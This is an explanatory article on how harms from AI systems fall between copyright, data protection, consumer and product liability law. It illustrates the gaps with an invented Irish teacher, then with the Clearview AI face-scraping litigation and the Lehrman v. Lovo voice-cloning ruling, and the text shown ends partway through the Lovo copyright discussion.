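# AI harms that fall between copyright, data protection, consumer and product liability law

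## What each law covers and how a harm passes between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in ways that no single body of law covers in full. A company may copy a person's face, voice or writing to build a system, and the system may imitate that person, spread falsehoods about them or injure the people who use it. Those affected mostly turn to four bodies of law. Copyright protects creative works, data protection law governs how organisations handle information about people, consumer law governs how businesses treat their customers, and product liability law makes producers pay for injuries that defective products cause. Each has its own tests for who may complain and about what, and a harm may not meet any of them.

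A *hand-off* occurs when a law does not cover a harm, or a court or regulator declines to apply it, on the ground that the harm belongs to another law, country or regulator. The term is descriptive and has no legal standing. A *gap* remains if, after every such refusal, the injured person has no claim and no regulator has power to act. An *enforcement gap* exists when a law does cover the harm on paper, but nobody manages to have it stopped or compensated. A hand-off also differs from an ordinary defeat. A court that finds a company's use of personal data lawful has applied data protection law and decided against the claimant. In a hand-off, the court finds that the law does not apply, and the claimant has to seek a remedy elsewhere.

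This section compares the four laws using an invented person, Orla Tierney, who teaches at a school in Cork, Ireland. The school's website shows a portrait of her by a local photographer, a charity has posted a recording of her reading a story aloud, and she writes a public blog about her recovery from cancer. An AI company in California collects all three and trains its models on them. One of its services identifies strangers from a photograph, another reads any text aloud in a voice very close to hers, and its chatbot answers questions about her life, sometimes wrongly. Tierney has never bought or used anything from the company.

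That makes her a *third party*, someone an AI system harms even though she is neither its customer nor its user. She has two kinds of claim. An *input claim* concerns what went into training a model, such as the text of her blog. An *output claim* concerns what the model produces, such as the imitation of her voice. She may win one and lose the other under the same statute.

### Copyright

A law's *subject matter* is the kind of thing it protects. Section 102 of the US Copyright Act (govinfo, *Title 17*) limits copyright to "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Tierney's blog posts and the portrait meet that test, though the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer. The recording is also a work, but the voice on it is not.

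The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of realistic digital imitations of people, takes the view that a replica of someone's image or voice alone does not infringe copyright. It cites, among other decisions, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), in which a federal appeals court reasoned that nobody can copyright a voice because its sounds are not "fixed".

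Copyright gives Tierney's life story only thin protection. Section 102(b) excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from copyright, and courts treat facts the same way. A company may infringe her copyright by reproducing her sentences, but its chatbot uses only unprotected facts if it recounts her illness in other words.

To win an infringement claim, a copyright owner must show that the company did something only the owner may do, such as reproducing or adapting the work. Distress at finding an account of one's cancer in a training set does not help prove this. Owners must go to court themselves, since no regulator pursues ordinary infringement for them. The Copyright Office administers the statute and advises Congress.

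Copyright therefore usually fails a person like Tierney because it doesn't cover what they want protected. Congress expected other laws to deal with some of what it left out. For example, the House committee noted in its 1976 report, which govinfo prints beside section 102, that an unrecorded improvisation would stay under state law. Complaints about a face or a voice also go to state law, where they may be blocked by *pre-emption*, the US rule by which federal law displaces state law claims on the same matter.

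### Data protection

Data protection law fits Tierney's case much better, because it protects the person the information describes, regardless of who owns the file. The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and the United Kingdom has its own version. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which covers the portrait, the recording and the blog. The duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are used.

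Some data have a narrower definition. A facial image becomes biometric data only through "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The portrait on the school's website is ordinary personal data, then, and the numerical template that the face-search service computes from it is biometric. (The regulation also has its own meaning for "third party", roughly an outsider to the data handling, which has nothing to do with customers or users.)

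Tierney can complain to a supervisory authority, the independent public body that each member state sets up to enforce the regulation, and she can sue, even if she was never a customer. The authority can act on an infringement alone, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that compensation under Article 82 also requires damage. That damage may be non-material, such as distress. Complaints against large companies often involve authorities in several countries. According to *General Data Protection Regulation*, a summary on the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex, a further regulation, (EU) 2025/2518, sets procedural rules for that cross-border enforcement.

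Article 2 of the GDPR excludes, among other things, processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" and processing by the authorities that prevent and prosecute crime. Someone who makes a cloned voice read a joke at home may therefore fall outside the regulation, but the company that supplied the voice is not exempt on that ground.

Article 3 of the European Union's regulation sets its *territorial scope*, meaning when it applies to conduct or companies abroad. The regulation covers processing in the context of a controller's establishment in the Union, wherever the processing happens. It also covers a controller with no establishment there if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, even for free, or to monitoring what they do there. Tierney's residence in Cork is therefore not enough for the regulation to apply.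 A Californian company with no European office or customers will reply that it monitors nobody and that American law governs its work.

Tierney's claim will therefore probably be refused because it was brought in the wrong place. Tierney can also lose under the regulation itself, since consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, but that loss would not pass the harm to another law.

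### Consumer law

The cloned voice could lead a customer to believe that Tierney had agreed to it. Consumer law deals with that sort of deception, but to protect the customer. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) protects consumers' economic interests. It defines a consumer as a natural person "acting for purposes which are outside his trade, business, craft or profession", and a trader as a person or company acting for purposes within one of these. It covers practices "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers". Products now include digital services and digital content.

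Under Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. If a practice predictably affects people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. The distortion must affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. Misleading statements about who has sponsored or approved a product can be unfair, so a false suggestion that Tierney licensed her voice might well breach the directive. However, the wrong in that case is the distortion of a customer's purchase, and Tierney made no purchase.

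Enforcement varies from country to country. Member states must let people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, go to court or to an administrative authority, and either may have the power to order a trader to stop, even without proof of actual loss. A later amendment added individual remedies, including compensation, but only for consumers, so Tierney again does not qualify. An authority could therefore stop the misleading advertisement without Tierney receiving anything for the use of her voice.

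The American counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, told the U.S. Copyright Office that there is "no AI exemption" from existing laws. It thought that imitating a person's voice and likeness might violate the Act, particularly if the imitation deceives consumers or exploits a creator's reputation. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case. Many states have similar statutes.

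The recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) of the EU directive on unfair commercial practices state that it is "without prejudice" to rules on contract, intellectual property and the health and safety aspects of products. That phrase does not bar a consumer claim merely because another law also covers the same event. Most harms that the directive excludes fall outside its definitions of consumer, trader or commercial practice. If a more specific EU rule on unfair practices conflicts with the directive, the specific rule prevails.

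### Product liability

Product liability law compensates people injured by unsafe products, without requiring proof that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. According to the European Parliament's summary, the new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, whose definition of a product left it unclear whether software was included. In the United States, product liability is largely state law, and courts have had to decide for themselves whether an AI service is a product.

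Any natural person, including a bystander, who suffers damage from a defective product may claim compensation. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person sues in a national court and does not have to pursue a foreign manufacturer, because an importer or authorised representative in the Union can also be liable. In that respect, Tierney's position is stronger than under the GDPR.

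Tierney has no claim under the directive because it does not cover her kind of damage. It covers a closed list, chiefly death, bodily or medically recognised psychological injury, property damage and lost data. Recital 24 adds that privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss (lost money without any injury to person or property) do not by themselves trigger liability, so she cannot claim for narration work she loses to a clone of her voice. A reader might have a claim if the chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice based on her blog. Even that claim would be open to dispute, because the European Union treats software, but not information, as a product, and a harmful chatbot answer seems to be both.

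### Laws that receive what the four refuse

Three other kinds of claim are often used at this point. One is the *right of publicity*, which in many US states lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. It grew out of privacy law, and a federal appeals court named it in 1953. The U.S. Copyright Office considered it perhaps the most apt state remedy for unauthorised replicas, but found large differences between states. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had no such right when the Office reported in 2024, and elsewhere a statute may protect only soldiers, professional performers or the dead. Many statutes cover only commercial uses. Tennessee has gone further than most by extending its law to simulated voices and to uses outside advertising.

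Defamation law protects reputation against false statements of fact communicated to others. It best fits the chatbot's errors about Tierney, provided that they would lower her in other people's eyes, which a wrong date of birth would not do. Most states also recognise false light, a tort (a civil wrong outside contract) that covers publicity giving a highly offensive false impression of someone, even without a defamatory statement.

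The third, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, applies only in that state. It forbids private companies to collect a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry unless they first inform the person in writing and obtain a written release. It does not cover photographs themselves. "Any person aggrieved" may sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for actual damages if those are higher. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover at most once for repeated collection of the same voiceprint or face scan by the same method. The Act does not apply to state and local government agencies in Illinois, or to contractors while they work for them. If Tierney lived in Chicago instead of Cork, Tierney would have a far more definite claim against the face-search service but still no remedy against the chatbot.

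### Risk, harm and damage

Much of the confusion about remedies comes from the word "harm". Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, found that many of the technologists who met lawyers at the workshop had taken "harm" as a general word for bad outcomes and did not know that it is a specific legal concept.

In *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, Li draws a finer distinction between risk, harm and damage. Risk is a burden that an activity may impose on others. Harm is a disadvantage that somebody has already suffered. Damage is harm that the law recognises as a ground for compensation, and that recognition is never automatic. The face-search service creates a risk of stalking from the day it opens. Tierney suffers harm once a stranger uses it to find her home. If she then moves, a court can calculate the cost of moving, but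 her fear is harder to value, and she may get no compensation for no longer being able to walk about unrecognised.

Regulation aimed at risk can therefore leave people without compensation when the harm occurs. Li gives the example of a recruitment system built on discriminatory data, whose victims cannot use product liability and must rely on data protection or equality law. A harder example is a social media platform that uses AI to manipulate its users. Users may not notice their loss of autonomy for years, and Li doubts that any law would treat that loss alone as damage. Li was writing about drafts, but the final product liability directive also leaves discrimination and privacy off its list of compensable damage.

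Legislatures can avoid this problem by not requiring proof of damage. Under BIPA, claimants receive a fixed sum for a violation, so they don't have to put a monetary value on the loss of a faceprint. European courts can order an end to an unfair commercial practice before anyone has lost money, but the order doesn't compensate anyone.

### Five grounds of refusal

Tierney faces five kinds of obstacle, all of which recur in real disputes. *Wrong subject matter* means that the law protects something else, as copyright protects the recording and not the voice. *Wrong claimant* means that the law recognises a wrong but gives the claim to someone else. Tierney wants to sue over the portrait, but that claim belongs to the photographer, who may not want to bring it. Under consumer law, the claim belongs to the deceived customer.

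*Wrong kind of damage* means that the law does not compensate the type of loss suffered, even where the claimant and the product both qualify. *Wrong place* means that the conduct or company is outside the law's territorial scope. If a claimant wins but a foreign company ignores the order, that is an enforcement gap, because the law did apply.

*Proof out of reach* also tends to produce enforcement gaps. To bring an input claim, Tierney must show that her recording was in the training data, and the company may be the only one that knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI, says it is unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose systems. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about companies' risk management is not public, and responsibility is spread over developers,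 application builders, deployers and users. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further and finds an emerging consensus that conventional liability law is ill-suited to autonomous and adaptive systems. The more cautious view is easier to defend as a general claim because the obstacles differ so much between laws.

European product liability law makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, and if the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the defendant may rebut this. These rules do not help with copyright or privacy claims. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased proof in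 claims based on fault, but, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* records, the Union never adopted it. Li had doubted that people would always have enough facts to obtain disclosure, since they may not notice discrimination by an opaque system.

The legislature may have intended a refusal on any of these grounds. Copyright leaves ideas free so that others can write about them. California's right of publicity exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns, and Ohio's exempts novels, plays and films, because people who could forbid every unwelcome portrayal could also block biography and satire. The European product liability directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, to avoid hampering research and innovation. Other omissions are matters that legislatures left for later. The House committee behind the US Copyright Act wrote in 1976 that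 there were "unquestionably other areas of existing subject matter" that its bill left unprotected and that a later Congress might want to protect.

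## Face scraping: Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York-based company, collects photographs of people from the public internet and sells searches of them. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, describes the product as "a search engine for faces" (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI*). The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, and lawsuits and investigations followed in North America and Europe. The people in the database are third parties, since Clearview copies their pictures whether or not they have dealt with it.

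### How the service works

Clearview's general counsel explained the system to a British tribunal in November 2022. *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a later appeal decision by the Upper Tribunal, reproduces the first tribunal's findings. Automated programs called scrapers visit public web pages and copy the images on them. They do not bypass passwords or privacy settings. Clearview's own general scraper avoids sites with instructions excluding search engines, but the outside contractors' scrapers ignore those instructions. Clearview stores each image with its web address, any accompanying text, and the name and description of the social media profile it came from.

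Software then discards pictures without a face. For each remaining face, a machine learning algorithm produces a *vector*, which is a long list of numbers. Similar faces get similar vectors, and the system stores these close together so that it can find them quickly. To identify someone, a customer uploads a photograph, known as a probe image. The system computes its vector, compares it with the stored ones and returns up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle marks a very close likeness, and an amber circle marks a weaker one. The customer decides whether the pictures show the same person.

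Clearview's database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day, which would add about 27 billion a year. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal put the number of images at "tens of billions".

One man's entry, which the regulator's barrister used in cross-examination, shows how much such a collection can reveal. The pictures showed him with the same child several times, with a possible partner, drinking, smoking, performing a particular song and carrying a handgun in his belt. Text on one page indicated that he was in Memphis, and the police had photographed him more than once. Clearview had gathered and sorted all of this before any customer searched for him.

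Clearview's early customers included private companies. Hamilton writes that since 2022 at the latest, it has served only American federal and state agencies and their contractors. However, the British tribunal found that when the regulator acted in 2022, Clearview also had clients in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

### Why copyright does not help the person pictured

Clearview stores whole photographs, but the copyright claim normally belongs to the photographer rather than the person pictured, as with Orla Tierney's school portrait. Social media platforms usually have only a licence to display their users' pictures, and their objections to scraping rest mainly on their terms of use. Several platforms, including Google and Twitter, demanded in 2020 that Clearview stop scraping.

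Tierney would own the copyright in a selfie, but she could complain only about the copying of that picture, and Clearview could still recognise her from any other. The vector is a set of measurements of her face, which no photographer created and copyright does not protect. The American plaintiffs in the case described below sued under privacy, publicity, unfair competition and even computer crime laws, but not for copyright infringement.

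### The British fine and the work for foreign police

Data protection law does protect the person pictured. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) used it to fine Clearview £7,552,800 and issue an enforcement notice ordering the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. The ICO found that Clearview had no lawful ground for using the data, had not told people about it and had not respected their rights to see, erase or object to it. It also found that Clearview had used biometric data unlawfully and had never carried out the required impact assessment.

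Clearview appealed against these findings and argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it. The tribunals considered jurisdiction first and, more than four years after the fine, have still not decided whether Clearview broke the rules.

The GDPR applies only to processing within its material and territorial scope. Material scope, set out in Article 2, concerns the kind of activity and excludes any activity "which falls outside the scope of Union law". Clearview had no office in the UK, so for territorial scope the ICO relied on Article 3(2)(b), which covers processing "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. Both the EU and UK versions of the GDPR matter because Clearview's conduct began before EU rules stopped applying in the UK at the end of 2020.

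The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, ruled for Clearview in October 2023 but agreed with the ICO on territorial scope. It reasoned that a description of behaviour normally needs a verb, so what someone is doing counts as behaviour but their height or hair colour does not. It held that Clearview's clients were monitoring behaviour when they used search results to learn where people were, what they did and whom they knew. It found that Clearview did not monitor anyone itself, but that its database was so closely connected with its clients' monitoring that Article 3 applied.

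Clearview won on material scope instead. The tribunal accepted that all of Clearview's clients did law enforcement or national security work for foreign governments. EU law does not govern what foreign governments do, so the tribunal concluded that Clearview's processing was outside the regulation too. A Londoner whose face came up in a search by a foreign police force would have had to rely on the foreign country's law for any protection.

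### The Upper Tribunal's reversal

The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. In its view, the exclusion in Article 2 only marks the division of power between the Union and its member states, which keep control of matters such as national security. It compared the Union to a members' club, whose rules would hardly need a clause about non-members. Foreign states are immune from regulation under international law, but Clearview sold them a service on commercial terms and did not claim to be their servant or agent. The judges knew of no authority extending the immunity to a private company in that position.

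The tribunal also read "monitoring" more broadly than the first tribunal had. The ICO's barrister gave the example of a hotel that films its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the footage, because it made the recording so that somebody could watch it. Clearview likewise gathers and sorts information about each person so that clients can use it later. The tribunal therefore found that Clearview monitors behaviour itself, and that its work is also related to its clients' monitoring. Either finding was enough to bring Clearview within Article 3.

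Clearview had serious arguments, the best of which was about how regulating it would affect its clients. If Britain makes a supplier delete faces, police in another country can no longer search for them. Clearview said this would indirectly regulate foreign states, and argued that its search and the client's upload were "two sides of the same coin". The judges replied that Clearview and its client carry out separate tasks, one after the other, and are no more merged than the parties to any other exchange of data. That seems to be the right answer to Clearview's claim of exemption, but regulation would still have a practical effect on foreign police.

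Clearview's second argument was that courts should give laws as little reach abroad as their words allow. It cited a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling that the Serious Fraud Office could not demand documents held overseas by an American company with no British presence. To argue that a good purpose does not justify stretching a statute, it also cited a 2017 judgment that the smoking ban, though meant to protect health, did not bind the Crown and so did not protect people in prisons. The tribunal found these cases of little help because the GDPR expressly applies abroad. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of Article 3.

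Clearview also complained that it could not know what clients did with their results, and that very few searches were likely to concern people in Britain. The judges pointed to its marketing materials, which advertised the service as a way to learn about people, not just identify them. They accepted that the small number of British searches might affect whether a penalty was proportionate, but not whether the ICO had the power to impose one.

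The ICO also said that, on Clearview's reading, no regulator would have power over any searches it ran for British police. The police process personal data under separate law enforcement rules, which cover "competent authorities" but not private suppliers. If a supplier fell outside the GDPR whenever its client did, neither set of rules would apply to Clearview's part of the work. The Upper Tribunal did not need to decide whether this would be absurd, but agreed that Clearview's reading could produce "surprising results".

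The ICO lost on one point, which concerned a trial of its service that Clearview gave some UK clients between June 2019 and March 2020. Those clients made 721 searches, which linked Clearview to Britain more directly than the foreign searches did. But the ICO had not pressed this argument before the first tribunal, and the Upper Tribunal refused to fault that tribunal for overlooking it.

### The Court of Appeal

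The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement welcoming the ruling, records that Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds as described by Privacy International, a charity that is supporting the regulator in the case:

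1. whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
2. whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients;
3. whether the processing escapes the UK GDPR because it is part of a service to foreign states.

To win its appeal, Clearview has to succeed on the first ground and at least one of the others. Privacy International argues that if Clearview monitors people itself, the appeal fails at once, because the company claims no immunity for its own activities. If Clearview does not monitor people itself, the regulator can still rely on its clients' monitoring, unless Clearview shows under the second ground that it is not linked to that monitoring or has the monitoring excluded under the third.

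The court does not appear to have given judgment yet. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court an order to delete data could end its business. If the regulator wins, the case returns to a new First-tier Tribunal, which will decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine should stand. If the fine stands, the regulator would still have to collect it from a company with no British office.

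### Fines in the European Union and orders in Canada

Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024 and threatened further penalties if the violations continued. Austria's authority found in 2023 that Clearview had broken the GDPR but did not fine it.

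The fines come to almost €96 million, and no authority is known to have collected any of it. Clearview has no establishment in the EU and says the GDPR does not apply to it. Its general counsel called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. Someone in Tierney's position in Cork faces an enforcement gap, because the authorities agree that the law protects her but have not been able to make Clearview obey it.

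In October 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR leaves criminal penalties to the member states, and Austria has them for some data protection violations. Collecting a fine from the company depends on finding its assets, but criminal proceedings against individual managers could affect them whenever they travelled to Europe. The complaint asks prosecutors to investigate, and they decide whether to bring charges.

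In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had collected people's images unlawfully. The federal commissioner could only make recommendations, but later that year British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered the company to stop and to delete the images. British Columbia's Supreme Court upheld that province's order in December 2024.

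An Alberta judge also found in 2025 that provincial privacy law applied to Clearview, but held that part of the law's rule on publicly available information restricted freedom of expression too much. That part of the ruling could help any company that collects public web pages. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* described Clearview as still fighting in the appeal courts of Canada and Britain.

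### Vermont's consumer case

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, so state officials and residents have relied on their own states' laws. Vermont's attorney general sued Clearview in March 2020, mainly under the state's consumer protection statute. The state argued that Clearview engaged in an unfair commercial practice by collecting photos of Vermonters' faces, including children's, without consent and selling access to them.

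The people photographed were not Clearview's customers, which would often defeat a private consumer claim. But an attorney general sues on behalf of the public and does not need to have bought anything. In September 2020, a state judge allowed the central unfairness claim to go ahead, without deciding whether Clearview had broken the statute. A win for the state would not necessarily bring any money to the people photographed.

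### Ten shares in Illinois, one share elsewhere

Residents of other states brought class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A federal court in Chicago took charge of eleven of these cases. The plaintiffs divided themselves into a nationwide class, covering everyone in the United States whose biometric data had been in the database, and four subclasses for states with laws more useful to their case.

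Illinois residents had the strongest claim by far, because the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) sets fixed sums that they can claim without proving loss. Facebook had recently paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over its own face recognition. California's statute on the commercial use of a person's identity offered $750, but that statute and the laws that the New York and Virginia residents used were not written with biometric data in mind.

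The nationwide class asked for a declaration of its rights and for money under *unjust enrichment*, a claim that the defendant unfairly kept something gained at another's expense. Hamilton considered that claim speculative because Clearview had copied photographs that were already public. The rules also differ from state to state. In New York, the district court dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because the state's narrower privacy statute displaced it, which left people without the more general remedy.

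According to the retired judge who mediated the settlement talks, Clearview could not have raised even tens of millions of dollars to pay a judgment. The parties therefore agreed on a payment equal to the value of a 23% stake in the company, due if Clearview was sold, merged or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. The class put Clearview's value in January 2024 at about $225 million, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

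Each Illinois resident was to receive ten shares of the fund, each resident of the other three states five shares, and everyone else one share. Hamilton gives no figure per person because the amount depends on how many people share the money. If there were one million shares in total, the payments before lawyers' fees would have been as follows.

| Place of residence | Main claims | Shares each | Payment each |
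|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | BIPA | 10 | $517.50 |
| California | Commercial use of identity, publicity, unfair competition, constitutional privacy | 5 | $258.75 |
| New York | State civil rights code | 5 | $258.75 |
| Virginia | Commercial use of identity, Computer Crimes Act | 5 | $258.75 |
| Any other state | Unjust enrichment, declaration of rights | 1 | $51.75 |

A million shares is a small number for a database of this size. If the whole US population had taken part, an Illinois resident would have received about 70 cents and an Ohio resident about 7 cents. Even if only Illinois residents had shared the fund, it could have paid at most 51,750 of them the $1,000 that BIPA sets for negligence. The shares were unequal because the states' laws differ, but the company's limited means would have kept every payment low.

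### Why the appeals court set the settlement aside

Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview's conduct and that it made people's compensation depend on the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. The Seventh Circuit rejected both objections on 13 July 2026. An order to stop would almost certainly have required a trial, which the class might have lost and which might have used up the company's money. The value of a stake in Clearview was uncertain, but so was the chance of collecting a judgment from a company that might go bankrupt.

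An earlier case had already given Illinois residents some protection. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out.

The British tribunal recorded that the company also blocked photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois, and stopped making vectors from images on web pages with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in the address. These filters depend on where a picture was taken or posted rather than where its subject lives. Clearview estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data, so the filters probably miss many pictures of Illinois residents. Clearview has since offered the opt-out in some other states whose new privacy laws required it, including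 California and Virginia.

The appeals court nevertheless set the settlement aside, because nobody had negotiated for the people who would receive only one share. Every named plaintiff who approved the deal belonged to one of the four favoured subclasses. A larger payment for Illinois residents meant a smaller one for everybody else, so a plaintiff with an Illinois claim could not be expected to bargain hard for someone in Ohio. The court did not find the ten-to-one ratio unfair, but held that no judge could tell whether it was fair unless the nationwide group had its own representatives and lawyers. Hamilton also saw a possible warning sign in the replacement of all eight original plaintiffs after they refused to agree.

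The case has gone back to the district court, and for now neither the Illinois resident nor the Ohio resident receives anything from the settlement. The parties may negotiate a new division or a different settlement, or go to trial. Hamilton left it to Congress and the state legislatures to decide whether such a business should be allowed. New York's senate had passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but the class action settlement would probably not have affected claims under future laws of that kind.

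## Cloned voices for sale: Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo, a start-up in Berkeley, California, sold subscriptions to Genny, a program that reads text aloud in artificial voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York, say that two of those voices were clones of their own. Unlike most of the people in Clearview's database, they had done business with the company they accuse, Lovo. They sued in a federal court in New York in May 2024, on behalf of themselves and other voice actors in the same position.

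Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on 10 July, let some claims go ahead and dismissed the rest. At this stage an American judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would give the plaintiffs a legal claim, so the actors still had to prove the claims that survived.

### The recordings and the clones

In October 2019 someone with the screen name "tomlsg" approached Sage on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The actors say he was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. Sage asked what he would do with her recordings. He answered that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, that nobody outside would hear them, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". She delivered them for $400.

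Another anonymous account contacted Lehrman in May 2020, and Lovo's lawyers later identified its user as a Lovo employee. The employee wanted recordings for "research purposes only" and described the research as internal and academic. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the company would use the scripts for nothing else and would not rearrange them. The employee agreed to both conditions, and Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200.

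The actors discovered the clones in July 2023, when they heard a podcast narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. The podcast's makers had generated the narration with a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was offering Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". According to the complaint, Kyle Snow was the program's default voice, and Lovo also used it in advertisements and tutorials. At a 2020 investor event, Lovo had played one of Sage's real recordings beside the clone, and later posted the presentation on YouTube. Lovo promised paying subscribers "full commercial rights" to everything they generated.

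The actors' lawyers demanded in August 2023 that Lovo stop using the two voices. Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales of the voices were negligible and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say both voices stayed available.

### The ruling claim by claim

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the service that the actors sold, not a sign of who supplied it |
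| Trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones, and the statute does not cover false statements about licensing |
| Copyright: Sage's recording in Lovo's marketing | Went ahead | Lovo had not bought the right to promote itself with the recording |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
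| Copyright: cloned output | Dismissed | Imitating a recording does not infringe copyright in it |
| Copyright: contributing to subscribers' infringement | Dismissed | The complaint did not show that any subscriber had copied the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Went ahead | The statute protects a living person's voice, including a digital clone of it |
| New York consumer law | Went ahead | Lovo promised subscribers rights that it could not give them |
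| Contract | Went ahead | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and identified no out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment and conversion (wrongful taking of property) | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |
| Unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces it, and it fails for the same reason as false association |

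### Trademark law and the voice as a product

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets people sue over a false suggestion that they are connected with a product, even if they have no registered trademark. Lovo argued that a voice alone could never qualify for protection and that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments. He saw no reason to exclude voices, since courts had already protected famous people's images and personas under the Act. The actors did not need to be famous, as long as enough customers might recognise them and be confused.

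The actors lost their trademark claim because a trademark has to identify who supplies a product, and clients pay voice actors for the sound itself. Oetken compared them with Babe Ruth's daughters, who in 1990 lost a case over photographs of the baseball player in a calendar. Ruth was recognisable, but his picture was part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who had published it. In a 1981 case, by contrast, a court thought that one pose of Elvis Presley, singing in a jumpsuit with a microphone, would probably count as a mark because advertising for his shows had made it familiar.

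Oetken also worried about human competitors. The Lanham Act does not require intent to copy or identical voices, so Sage could sue a newcomer to the profession whose natural voice happened to sound similar. Trademark rights can also pass to someone else. Jacques Cousteau had assigned his to a society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. These objections have little to do with Lovo, which copied the actors on purpose, but without an intent requirement it is hard to distinguish a deliberate clone from a natural resemblance under the Act.

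The false advertising claim failed for narrower reasons. Lovo may have misled subscribers about their commercial rights, but the Act covers false statements about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin", and a licence is none of these. The actors themselves also alleged that customers preferred the clones because they were cheaper and needed nobody's consent. Oetken accepted that this might harm the actors, but a false advertisement had not caused that harm.

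### Copyright and imitation

Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of copyright in a sound recording controls copies of "the actual sounds fixed in the recording", but not separate recordings of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the original. Converting a CD to MP3 files therefore copies the recording, but singing a perfect imitation of it does not.

Genny's clips were imitations in this sense because they reproduced qualities such as pitch, timbre and breathiness in sentences the actors had never recorded. Oetken held that using advanced technology made no difference, and that a voice is in any case too abstract for copyright to protect. He did not decide what would happen if a clone exactly recreated an existing recording.

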